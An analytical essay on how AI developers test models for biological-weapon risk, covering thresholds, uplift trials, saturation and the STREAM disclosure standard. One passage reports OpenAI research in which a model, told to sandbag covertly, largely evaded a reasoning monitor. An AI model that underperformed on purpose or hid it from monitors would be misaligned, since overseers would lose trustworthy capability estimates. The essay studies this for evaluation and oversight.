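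Expert baselines come from people who agreed to take part, not from a random sample. Their scores depend on how much time they had, whether they could look things up and how closely the questions matched their work. SecureBio often gives each expert only some of the questions. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on World Class Bio except one, who had answered two questions. Developers who report a baseline should therefore include the number of experts, how many questions each one answered and the range of their scores.

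### Anthropic's revised threshold

A developer can also change what counts as dangerous by rewriting its policy. Anthropic did this on May 26, 2026, when it changed its threshold for novel weapons. The February wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), covered a model that could "significantly help" threat actors to make or obtain and deploy weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

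In the current wording, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for a world-leading specialist throughout the process, from design to deployment. Footnotes add that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes, that there might be hundreds of such specialists in the world, and that the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

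The change made some parts of the threshold harder to reach, but it lowered the required harm from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable to it or worse. The fixed comparison with 2023 is also useful, because otherwise, to reach the threshold, each new model would have to add to the help people already get from the last one.

Anthropic's stated reason, that the new text better tracks the threat it is worried about, has some merit. If a shortage of specialists stops most programmes, help that leaves the shortage in place may not make an attack much more likely. "Significantly help" is also vague enough that two careful evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model had met that standard.

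The practical effect became clearer in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its Risk Report, says its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. The models might therefore satisfy the old test's requirement of significant help, which Anthropic removed before reaching this verdict. They would not necessarily have crossed the old threshold, though, because it also required greater potential harm. The timing was also awkward, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 two days after the change took effect.

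thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording looks only at substitution for experts and may miss other ways a model could help. He also has a broader complaint. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects Anthropic or any other leading developer to change the threshold or find another way round it. The original purpose of these commitments was to settle the response beforehand, when nobody was under pressure to release a particular model. He accepts that companies sometimes need to relax a rule, because a rule that nobody could ever relax would have to be weak from the start. But he wants much stronger grounds for a change when a release is pending, and thinks companies should bear some cost to honour a threshold even after they have come to think it mistaken.

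He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger even if their rules miss it, and he thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions have seemed good so far. This is somewhat reassuring about the companies' judgement, but it means outsiders are relying on that judgement more than on the written threshold.

The new wording also leaves a lot to opinion, because no single test score shows that a model can replace a leading specialist. When Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold, it relied mostly on experts who had tried to get useful help from the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance inadequate. Reviewers agreed that the model was probably below the threshold, but noted that Anthropic may have used fewer than ten experts and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

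Anthropic publishes dated versions of its policy with the changes marked, so readers can see when a threshold moved. It could make a change like this one easier to trust by judging the next model against both the old and the new wording. Readers could then see whether the rewording affected the verdict on that model, and if it did, Anthropic would have to defend the change for that specific case.

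## Judging what a score says about real danger

A developer can usually learn less from a score above a danger threshold than from one below it. A model must have the knowledge that a written test measures to be dangerous, but a harmless model may have it too. Ho and Berg therefore take a low score as a good sign that a model adds little risk, and call a high score highly ambiguous.

Some invented figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerous. Dangerous models score above the threshold 95% of the time, and harmless ones do so 60% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives

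P(dangerous, given a high score) = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.19 / 0.67 ≈ 28%

P(dangerous, given a low score) = (0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 0.01 / 0.33 ≈ 3%

The high score adds only eight percentage points, because most harmless models would get one too. The low score cuts the estimate to less than a sixth of what it was. A harder or more realistic test would make a high score more informative. If only 10% of harmless models scored above the threshold, a high score would raise the estimate to 70%.

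Anthropic had clearly ruled out danger for every earlier model, but it could not do so for Claude Opus 4. It therefore gave the model stricter safeguards in 2025, although it had not shown that the model was dangerous. Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified, but they found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons.

### When a low score stops reassuring

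The 3% figure assumes that the test brought out everything the model could do. But the prompts may be poor, a necessary tool may be missing, or the model may refuse to answer. Any of these problems could keep a model below the threshold, whether or not it is dangerous.

| Chance of a fault | Chance that the model is dangerous after a low score | After a high score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 28% |
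| 10% | 7% | 28% |
| 30% | 13% | 28% |
| 50% | 16% | 28% |

This kind of fault can't produce a high score, so a high score means the same in every row. But even a 10% chance of a fault more than doubles the risk that remains after a low score. Assuming a 10% chance isn't especially pessimistic, given that Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques.

Extra tests help less if they share a set-up. Without faults, low scores on two independent tests would bring the estimate down to 0.4%. With a 10% chance of a fault that affects both tests, two low scores would leave it at 9%, which is higher than after one low score. This is because the second low score makes it more likely that the set-up is broken, in which case neither score is evidence about the model.

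An evaluator can guard against mistaking a poor set-up for a weak model by including tasks that the model should be able to do. On the AAV test, for example, Astra missed the threshold but clearly beat the simple comparison method. The set-up therefore let Astra do some useful work, which makes its low score more believable than a score near zero would have been.

A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Models can sometimes recognise that they are taking a test, and OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its studies of Astra's behaviour. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on the public WMDP questions, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitoring program that read its reasoning caught it on fewer than 11% of the questions where it held back. The same program caught GPT-5.6 Sol on nearly all of the questions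 where that model held back.

OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. This finding shows what Astra can do under instruction, not that it would choose to fail a test. When OpenAI told Astra only that something was monitoring its reasoning, the monitor did about as well as before. A drop of 16 points would not have hidden Astra's result on the Virology Capabilities Test, which was far above the threshold, but it could matter on ProtocolQA, where Astra fell short by only 13 points before adjustment for refusals.

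Deliberate underperformance would also damage a test more than an ordinary fault does if only dangerous models held back. In the example above, if half of the dangerous models hid their ability and none of the harmless ones did, a low score would raise the developer's estimate from 20% to 25%.

### Hands-on skill and equipment

Sceptics doubt that even an accurate high score is much evidence about weapons, because no written test measures physical skill. People learn to keep a cell culture free of contamination mainly by doing it. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, says that making a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Sceptics also point to equipment, and virologists whom Ho and Berg cite say that a suitable laboratory is expensive to assemble and run, and hard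 to acquire unnoticed.

Ho and Berg accept part of this but think it goes too far. Expert virologists do not seem to regard physical skill as a much greater obstacle than the others. Much unwritten knowledge also involves judgement, which a written test can partly measure, so a high score should still worry anyone who was relying on it as a barrier. Many people already have access to the equipment, and an attacker may not need a full laboratory. They conclude that the danger is hard to rule out and that only physical trials could properly answer the sceptics.

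The reply about equipment is weaker than it looks, at least for the High threshold. That threshold describes novices, and people who already work in a well-equipped laboratory tend to have training. A model might still help them, but the developer would then have to measure how much it adds to their existing skills.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people use "tacit knowledge" for abilities that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn hands-on techniques, such as measuring small volumes of liquid, in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose a failure no manual covers takes years. They consider diagnosis a real barrier but think the simplest routes to harm need only the hands-on techniques. As evidence that basic skills are common,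 they mention the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, an engineering biology competition, each year.

But most of those students have teachers and a working laboratory, so their success is weak evidence of how someone working alone would do. That person would also have to know which problems were routine. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment that put beginners in a laboratory without a teacher.

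### A randomised trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run by Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had already received four hours of training in using such models.

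The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, between June and August 2025. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory, but the staff gave them no protocols or technical help. The five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using the gene-therapy virus AAV. Participants had to measure liquids accurately, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce the virus and measure RNA. The main outcome, which the team had registered in advance, was success at all three middle tasks. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

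Four people in the group with models (5.2%) completed the three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. Even that result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059), but met it among participants who attended at least 35 sessions.

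After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimates that access to AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no benefit, but the model gives an 85.5% chance that there was some. The group with AI access also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Because the team chose the combined analysis after seeing the low completion numbers, it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

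In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the organisation says the result gives it "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems right. The trial was poor at detecting a moderate effect, however. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂:

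n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, over four times as many as Active Site had.

For the models of mid-2025, the trial supports the sceptics' warning about written tests. Participants could use OpenAI's o3, which had scored about twice the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test, but the help made little measurable difference to the main outcome. The trial also gives some support to Jia and colleagues, since more than half of the internet group grew cells without a teacher, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be much harder. Few people in either group completed the later tasks.

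Some of the trial's conditions made success easier than in a real attack, and others made it harder. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. But participants had at most 156 hours, could not study the subject at home and had no reason to persist for years. Ho and Berg had warned in 2025 that laboratory trials might overestimate or underestimate the danger for reasons like these.

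### What newer models might change

The trial provides much less evidence about the models of 2026. GPT-5 became available to participants only on August 7, 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived four days before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

If the models failed to help because they gave bad advice, better models could make a large difference, but they would make little if the obstacle was participants' poor manual skills. Joe Torres, who co-led the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models often quickly gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

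Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this by reading the participants' conversations and notebooks, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. Its first step, choosing the right fragments from a list of 17, needs no physical skill. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, which suggested that most had failed at the physical lab work.

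But many of the 56 had asked for several fragments, including wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more chose the wrong method, which left 29 people whose plan could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about double the rate the original count implied.

The 41% may overstate how often beginners can do the physical work, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. But the reanalysis does show that bad plans stopped many participants before their lab skills were tested. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and RAND, also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes and answer badly worded questions much better. They reasonably expect future trials to find more uplift, although better answers to old questions don't guarantee that a beginner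 will ask the right ones or follow the advice correctly.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners with and without models on eight sets of biology tasks that needed no laboratory. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, these beginners beat experts who had only the internet. The laboratory estimate of 1.42 is far lower, but the two studies used different people, tasks and measures, so the gap doesn't measure how much of a barrier physical skill is.

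Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than beginners using models, so the beginners were not using them as well as they could have. Active Site's participants may have had the same problem. Two-fifths of those with models never uploaded a photograph for advice, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, participants who used the models more were not measurably better at growing cells, so heavier use might not have changed the result.

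A trial with current models could settle much of this, but no newer randomised trial in a laboratory seems to have appeared by late 2026. METR (2026) puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, both of which are written tests. Time is a greater obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year and its results came out six months after the last session. Developers can also rerun a written test on every new model at little cost, whereas each trial needs new participants. Ho and Berg suggest running trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months. Between trials, developers would have to rely on written tests and use the latest trial to judge how much a high score means.

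### When private tests saturate too

Keeping a test private protects it from leaks, but models can still saturate it as they improve. The internal hacking test that OpenAI retired had become saturated, even though the company had chosen its challenges for their difficulty. An internal software-engineering test was also nearing saturation. OpenAI suspects that two biology tests, the Gryphon questions and TroubleshootingBench, are at or near saturation, and it may retire them too.

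This is surprising for TroubleshootingBench, since Astra got fewer than half of the questions right before adjustment for refusals. Perhaps some of the remaining questions have disputed answers, or recent models have stopped improving on them. If OpenAI drops both tests, the only ones left for the High level will be the Virology Capabilities Test, which Astra passes easily, and ProtocolQA, which uses artificial errors. Dropping them won't affect the safeguards much while OpenAI treats its leading models as High anyway, but it would make it harder to argue that a future model deserved a lower rating.

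Anthropic has a similar problem with AI research. It says its clearest tests no longer show gains. Flat scores on such tests could mean that progress has stopped or that the tests can't measure it.

OpenAI has replaced part of its cybersecurity testing with tests on real software. Its own specialists had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, both widely used and well defended. They supervised for safety and checked the results but gave the model no ideas or directions. Astra had web access and could direct up to 64 helper agents. It found unknown flaws in the browser and broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual defences. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's access.

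This kind of test reverses the asymmetry, so a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that does the dangerous thing has more or less shown that it can, while a model that fails may only have needed more time or a better set-up. In the invented 20% example, suppose dangerous models succeed at such a task half of the time and harmless ones only 1% of the time. A success would raise the estimate to 93%, while a failure would lower it only to 11%.

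Astra's results with Irregular, a security company that also tested it, show why a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its tests ran without public internet access, and the two organisations may define "hardened" slightly differently. A developer with only Irregular's results might have placed Astra below the Critical threshold.

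Biology has no close equivalent, because nobody can responsibly test a model by making a dangerous new virus with its help. The nearest substitutes are trials with harmless organisms, which are slow, and the opinions of specialists who have tried to get dangerous help from the model.

### Relying on experts and staff

Specialists can notice things that a scoring program can't, such as an idea that is original but impractical. Astra produced a high-scoring answer on SecureBio's test of getting past DNA-screening systems, but SecureBio's experts doubted that the plan would be efficient or reliable in practice, which made the answer look less dangerous than it would have from the score alone.

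Experts are less reliable at predicting how much a model will help other people. Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) estimated that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. The real figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the forecasters overestimated both the beginners' ability and how much the models would help. The trial team's own planning figures, 18.8% and 40.4%, were further off. But the team underestimated how many beginners would manage to grow cells, so experts don't always exaggerate what beginners can do.

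Estimating danger from a measurement of uplift takes judgment, even when the measurement is good. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely. They apparently expected other obstacles to limit how much the extra help mattered. Their risk estimates converged after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Such agreement is some help to a developer that needs a single number, but people can also agree on a wrong answer.

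A developer that relies on expert opinion can at least make that opinion possible to check. It can ask each specialist for a probability before they talk to one another, and publish all the answers. It can also have them assess an older model that everyone considers safe, without saying which model is which. If they can't tell the two apart, their opinion of the new one isn't worth much.

To find out whether a model is speeding up AI research, a company can survey its researchers about how much more they get done with it. They know the work well, but they have to compare their output with what they would have done without the model, which they can't observe. Their answers may also be biased if they own shares in the company or helped build the model.

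The Active Site trial gives some reason to doubt such impressions. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups did the same work and succeeded at about the same rate. The participants were laboratory beginners, not AI researchers, but they too had difficulty judging a situation they weren't in.

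METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured uplift directly instead of asking about it. METR randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

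This is more convincing than a survey because nobody had to guess how they would have done with the other model. But it was one task, chosen partly because the result is easy to measure, and METR published it as an early note with less review than its full research. It also compares two models with each other, so it gives no figure for working without AI. And a speed-up on one kind of work shrinks when spread over a whole job. If a fraction f of a researcher's time goes on work that a model speeds up s times, the overall speed-up is

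1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes a researcher 1.8 times as fast at tasks that take up half of their working time, they finish the whole job only about 1.3 times as fast. A company would need to know how its researchers spend their time before it could turn a result like METR's into a claim about the pace of its research.

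## Deciding what to publish

Once a developer has reached a conclusion about its model, it has to decide how much of the evidence to publish. Readers need enough detail to find mistakes. Some of that detail would also help an attacker, but most of it contains nothing about weapons.

### What each part of a report gives away

| Part of the report | What a reader gains | What a malicious reader gains | Harmless substitute |
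|---|---|---|---|
| Threat addressed | Can judge whether the test fits the danger | A detailed scenario could serve as a plan | The type of attacker, the general kind of agent and the difficult step, with no pathogen named |
| Sample questions | Sees the format and difficulty | Hints about which problems matter | A redacted question, or a harmless one of the same build |
| Answers | Can check the answer key | Possibly the very step that an attacker lacks | Who wrote and checked the key, and how often experts disputed it |
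| Scoring rules | Knows what a mark represents | Usually little, though a detailed marking guide can contain the answer | The rule in general terms, and the highest possible score |
| Elicitation | Can judge whether the developer tried hard enough | Ways to get more out of a model or past its safeguards | Tools, time limits and number of attempts, without the exact prompts |
| Scores | Can compare models and see how close a result was | Learns which model is most capable | The result relative to the threshold |
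| Baselines | Can tell whether a score is high | Almost nothing | None needed |
| Reasoning to the verdict | Can look for the weak step | Perhaps learns which obstacle a model removes | An argument that refers to tests and thresholds, without the content of the questions |

The answers are the part of an evaluation that developers have the strongest case for withholding. Few readers could check an answer about virology, and the rest may still learn something from how many experts reviewed the answer key.

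Deciding whether to publish sample questions is harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) includes an invented question to show how redaction could work. The question asks for a laboratory procedure, and bracketed labels replace the pathogen, the property to be changed and the steps of the answer. The reader can still see the format, the approximate length of the missing passages and a note that the question is about average in difficulty. A specialist could tell that the test requires long, detailed procedures, but not whether the reference answer is correct.

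Even a redacted question reveals that somebody thinks this kind of change is worth testing. A harmless question, like the earlier one about strawberry DNA, avoids this problem but doesn't show how close the real questions come to a weapon. A developer could publish one of each, since each provides something the other lacks.

Details of elicitation often get only a line or two, but they can change a score substantially. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. On one set of Meta's cyber tests, other researchers raised a score from 5% to 100% by running the model better. A developer can safely publish the number of attempts and the list of tools, but it has a better reason to withhold prompts that get a model past its safety training.

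### The STREAM standard

STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", is a checklist for system cards. McCaslin and colleagues, who include staff of METR, SecureBio and the policy research group GovAI, published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The first version has 28 criteria. It covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology and offers only preliminary advice on uplift trials.

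| Group | Criteria | What the developer should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which threat the test concerns, which scores would count for or against danger, and a sample question with its answer |
| Test construction and marking | 9 | The number and format of questions, who wrote and checked the key, who or what marked the answers, and how well markers agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts, tools and limits |
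| Model performance | 3 | Suitable summary scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baselines | 5 | How many experts took the test, their qualifications, scores and working conditions, or the reason for having none and another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The verdict and its evidence, what would have overturned it, expected progress, how long staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

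Some criteria apply only to certain tests. For example, a developer doesn't need to describe the graders for a multiple-choice test. Each criterion has a minimum standard, worth half a point, and a full standard, worth one point. A developer earns half a point for publishing one sample question and answer, redacted if necessary, and the other half for saying how typical the sample is. It also earns half a point for reporting margins of error, and the other half for also stating how many times it ran the test.

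The information has to appear in the developer's own report. A developer that leaves out expert scores gets no credit for them, even if the benchmark's makers published them in a separate paper. McCaslin and colleagues want all the evidence in one place so that readers don't miss important facts.

A developer doesn't lose points for withholding hazardous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body. This preserves some outside scrutiny, although readers must then judge the examiner as well as the developer. McCaslin and colleagues also provide a three-page template and a model answer for each criterion. In writing the answers, they found that many criteria needed only a few sentences.

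The standard measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it thoroughly and get full marks. The scoring also gives as much credit for stating the number of questions as for explaining what would have changed the conclusion. The list of missing items is therefore more useful than the total score.

### Three reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. All three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the developers could not have written them to fit it.

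Two analysts graded most of the tests separately, then met with the third to settle disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. Since all three had helped write STREAM, the study can't show whether other people would choose the same criteria or grade the tests the same way.

OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for its short-answer version of ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted across the reports, 16 were partly met by at least one report and eight were fully met by at least one, so developers could make much of the improvement that Reed and colleagues recommend by copying one another.

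No report met the other seven. Reed and colleagues found no sample questions, no full account of elicitation and no specific statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The lack of samples was most serious for private tests. Anthropic, for instance, used 33 unpublished questions on knowledge of biological weapons. Readers couldn't tell whether these required facts or plans, or how detailed an answer had to be.

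Missing details could also hide a difference between models. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 an easier version of the Virology Capabilities Test, with one correct option per question, and both scored 59%. A reader of the o3 report would have thought the new model was no better at virology than the old one. But when SecureBio later tested them under its stricter recommended rules, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI was hardly concealing the difference, since it had said that it used the single-answer format and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation.

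Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. This comparison is also flawed, because Gemini took an easier version of the virology test than the experts did. Reed and colleagues could point out the mismatch only because both versions were public.

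### OpenAI's reports in late 2026

OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra is better in several ways. OpenAI says it used SecureBio's preferred settings for the virology test. It gives a threshold for every biology test and explains where each came from. Reed and colleagues had urged OpenAI in 2025 to share its thresholds more publicly. OpenAI also gives scores with and without an adjustment for refusals, and explains why it retired two tests. A change log records corrections made after publication, including revised scores on a health test that OpenAI had set up wrongly.

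The biology chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates the tests used to assess each capability level from "additional informational assessments". This meets one of McCaslin and colleagues' requests, that a developer say which tests its verdict depends on.

Some of the gaps from 2025 remain. OpenAI gives no sample questions in its account of Astra's four High-level biology tests. It says it tried a variety of elicitation methods "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant" (scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps), but it doesn't specify which methods it used on which test.

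These improvements are OpenAI's and don't show that the other two developers have changed. One small sign suggests Anthropic still leaves out some basic details. Outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 noted that the company may have consulted fewer than ten experts, which suggests the exact number was unclear. Only a repeat of the 2025 comparison, with new reports from all three companies, could show whether the industry has improved.

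### One test at three levels of detail

TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's private test of laboratory know-how, can show how useful each level of disclosure is. The full version below uses OpenAI's published facts about Astra. Italics mark details that STREAM calls for but OpenAI's account of the test omits.

> **Full.** TroubleshootingBench measures whether a model can find and correct mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures. It concerns the risk that a novice could create a known biological threat. Scientists with PhDs wrote 52 procedures and three short-answer questions on each, 156 in all, and independent experts reviewed them. *A sample question and answer, redacted if necessary, and how typical they are. Who or what marked the answers, by what rule, and how often other markers agreed.*
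>
> Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% with refusals counted as correct. *The exact version tested, its prompts, tools and time limits, the number of runs and the margin of error.* Twelve other scientists with PhDs took the test, and the 80th-percentile score was 36.4%, which OpenAI uses as its threshold. *How OpenAI recruited them, how long they had and what they could look up.* The test may be close to saturation. Astra also passed two of the three other High-level tests, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution. *Which results would have led to a different verdict.*

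Astra scored 48% on a private test of 156 short-answer questions about laboratory troubleshooting, above the 36% threshold based on human experts' scores. OpenAI treats the model as High in biology.

> **Bare verdict.** After testing Astra's knowledge of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI treats the model as High in biology.

| Claim | Can a reader test it from the full version? | From the summary? | From the bare verdict? |
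|---|---|---|---|
| Astra did better than strong experts | Yes, allowing for uncertainty in both scores | Partly, because the uncertainty in the experts' score is missing | No |
| Refusals lowered the score | Yes | No | No |
| The questions need unwritten know-how | Partly, from the sample and how the authors wrote the questions | No | No |
| The marking was fair | Partly, from the rule and the agreement between markers | No | No |
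| Astra belongs in the High category | Yes, by checking the reasoning and the other results | Only as far as one score can show | No |

The first row shows how much the extra facts can matter. A reader can work out from the summary that Astra's score has a standard error of about 4 points. Its 12-point lead over the threshold is then about three standard errors, which looks safe.

A reader of the full version would also learn that the questions come in groups of three and that only 12 scientists set the baseline. Suppose, as in the earlier illustrations, that results within a group have a correlation of 0.3 and that the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The combined standard error is then about 6.5 points, and the lead shrinks to 1.9 standard errors. If refusals count as correct, the lead is 27 points, or about 4.2 standard errors. The reader would therefore see that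 Astra's lead is fairly uncertain on its raw score but clear on its adjusted score, and would want to know which version of the model OpenAI tested.

OpenAI published enough for this calculation, so its actual account is more detailed than the summary but less detailed than the full version. Most of the missing details would fit in a paragraph. An attacker would learn nothing about biology from any of them except the sample question and perhaps the prompts and marking rules.

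### Anthropic's acquisition trial

In its 2025 report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic described a controlled trial of how much the models helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. The group without a model scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for concern was a fivefold uplift. If the scores were percentages of full marks, five times 25% would be 125%, and no model could ever have reached the threshold. In general, if the comparison group scores b and the highest possible score is M, the greatest possible uplift is

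M / b

With a maximum of 100% and a baseline of 25%, the ratio can be at most four. A baseline of 10% would have allowed a ratio of ten. A developer that sets a required ratio before a trial may therefore find afterwards that the comparison group did too well for anyone to reach that ratio.

Anthropic may have meant something else by uplift. The threshold could have applied to the odds of success, so that a score of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, would have to rise to 62.5%, or odds of 5 to 3. It could also have applied to the chance of completing a plan with several stages. If a plan had two independent stages and the score was the chance of success at each, raising the score from 25% to about 56% would make the whole plan five times as likely to succeed. These are guesses, but they show that the same words could describe an impossible threshold or one that a good model might reach.

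Anthropic could have prevented the confusion by stating the highest possible score and exactly which quantity had to increase fivefold. Neither fact is hazardous. McCaslin and colleagues mention this trial as an example of evidence that could be valuable, but is somewhat less so if outsiders can't examine the method.

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 its stricter safeguards even though the threshold was unclear, so the lack of clarity mattered more for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic kept that model under its ordinary safeguards, saying it was below the thresholds of concern. To check that conclusion, a reader would need to know whether any model could have exceeded those thresholds.

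### The expert exercise on GPT-6.2

OpenAI had a much better reason for secrecy in the exercise described earlier, in which two experts in pandemic science used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for new biological threats. Any good idea they found would itself have been dangerous. OpenAI published only the overall verdict from the internal report, which Turner quotes. It said that the model "shows weakness" at this task and struggles to combine known concepts into new threats.

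OpenAI did describe some of the method. The exercise was a pilot. The experts gave the model short, open-ended prompts, like those an attacker without specialist knowledge might write when just starting to look for ideas.

This description lets readers see a limit they could not have seen from the verdict alone. OpenAI's Critical threshold for new threats is about helping an expert. An expert attacker would probably ask much more specific questions and recognise a promising answer that a beginner would miss. So even if the verdict is correct, it is only indirect evidence that the model is below Critical.

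Without revealing any ideas, OpenAI could have stated how many hours the experts spent, how many ideas they judged and on what scale, whether an earlier model did better, and what they would have counted as a strong result. Readers also can't tell whether the rest of the report qualifies the quoted verdict. An outside body that had read the whole report could tell them in a sentence.

SecureBio's pre-release testing of the same model was easier to publish because it mostly concerned benchmarks and refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) lists the versions the nonprofit tested and when it had access to them. It reports mixed changes since earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability, and refers readers to a technical report for the results, methods and limitations. This much detail wouldn't suit a list of new threats, but much of the information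 about versions, dates and methods would be just as harmless there.

### Omissions that hazard doesn't explain

Critics often say that developers use hazard as a general excuse for withholding results. The 2025 comparison allows a fairly direct test of this, because all three companies reported results on some form of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind left out the expert scores that OpenAI and Anthropic published, and those two left out the margins of error that Google DeepMind published. Neither kind of number contains information about how to make a weapon.

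By a rough count, only seven of the 28 STREAM criteria could expose sensitive information. They cover the threat description, the sample question, the instructions to human or automated markers, attempts to get past safeguards, other elicitation methods, and the reasoning behind the verdict. The rest cover details such as the number of questions, the experts' qualifications and how long staff had to consider the results. Reed and colleagues point out that developers could fill some gaps by summarising a benchmark's original paper.

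The criticism is therefore right about most omissions but weaker for some of the criteria that no developer met. Publishing a sample question or a full list of prompts could be hazardous, and a published question could end up in training data. These risks don't justify leaving out samples altogether, though, because OpenAI had shown in a 2024 study that it could publish redacted questions. Reed and colleagues also argue that a single example would cause far less contamination than a whole test.

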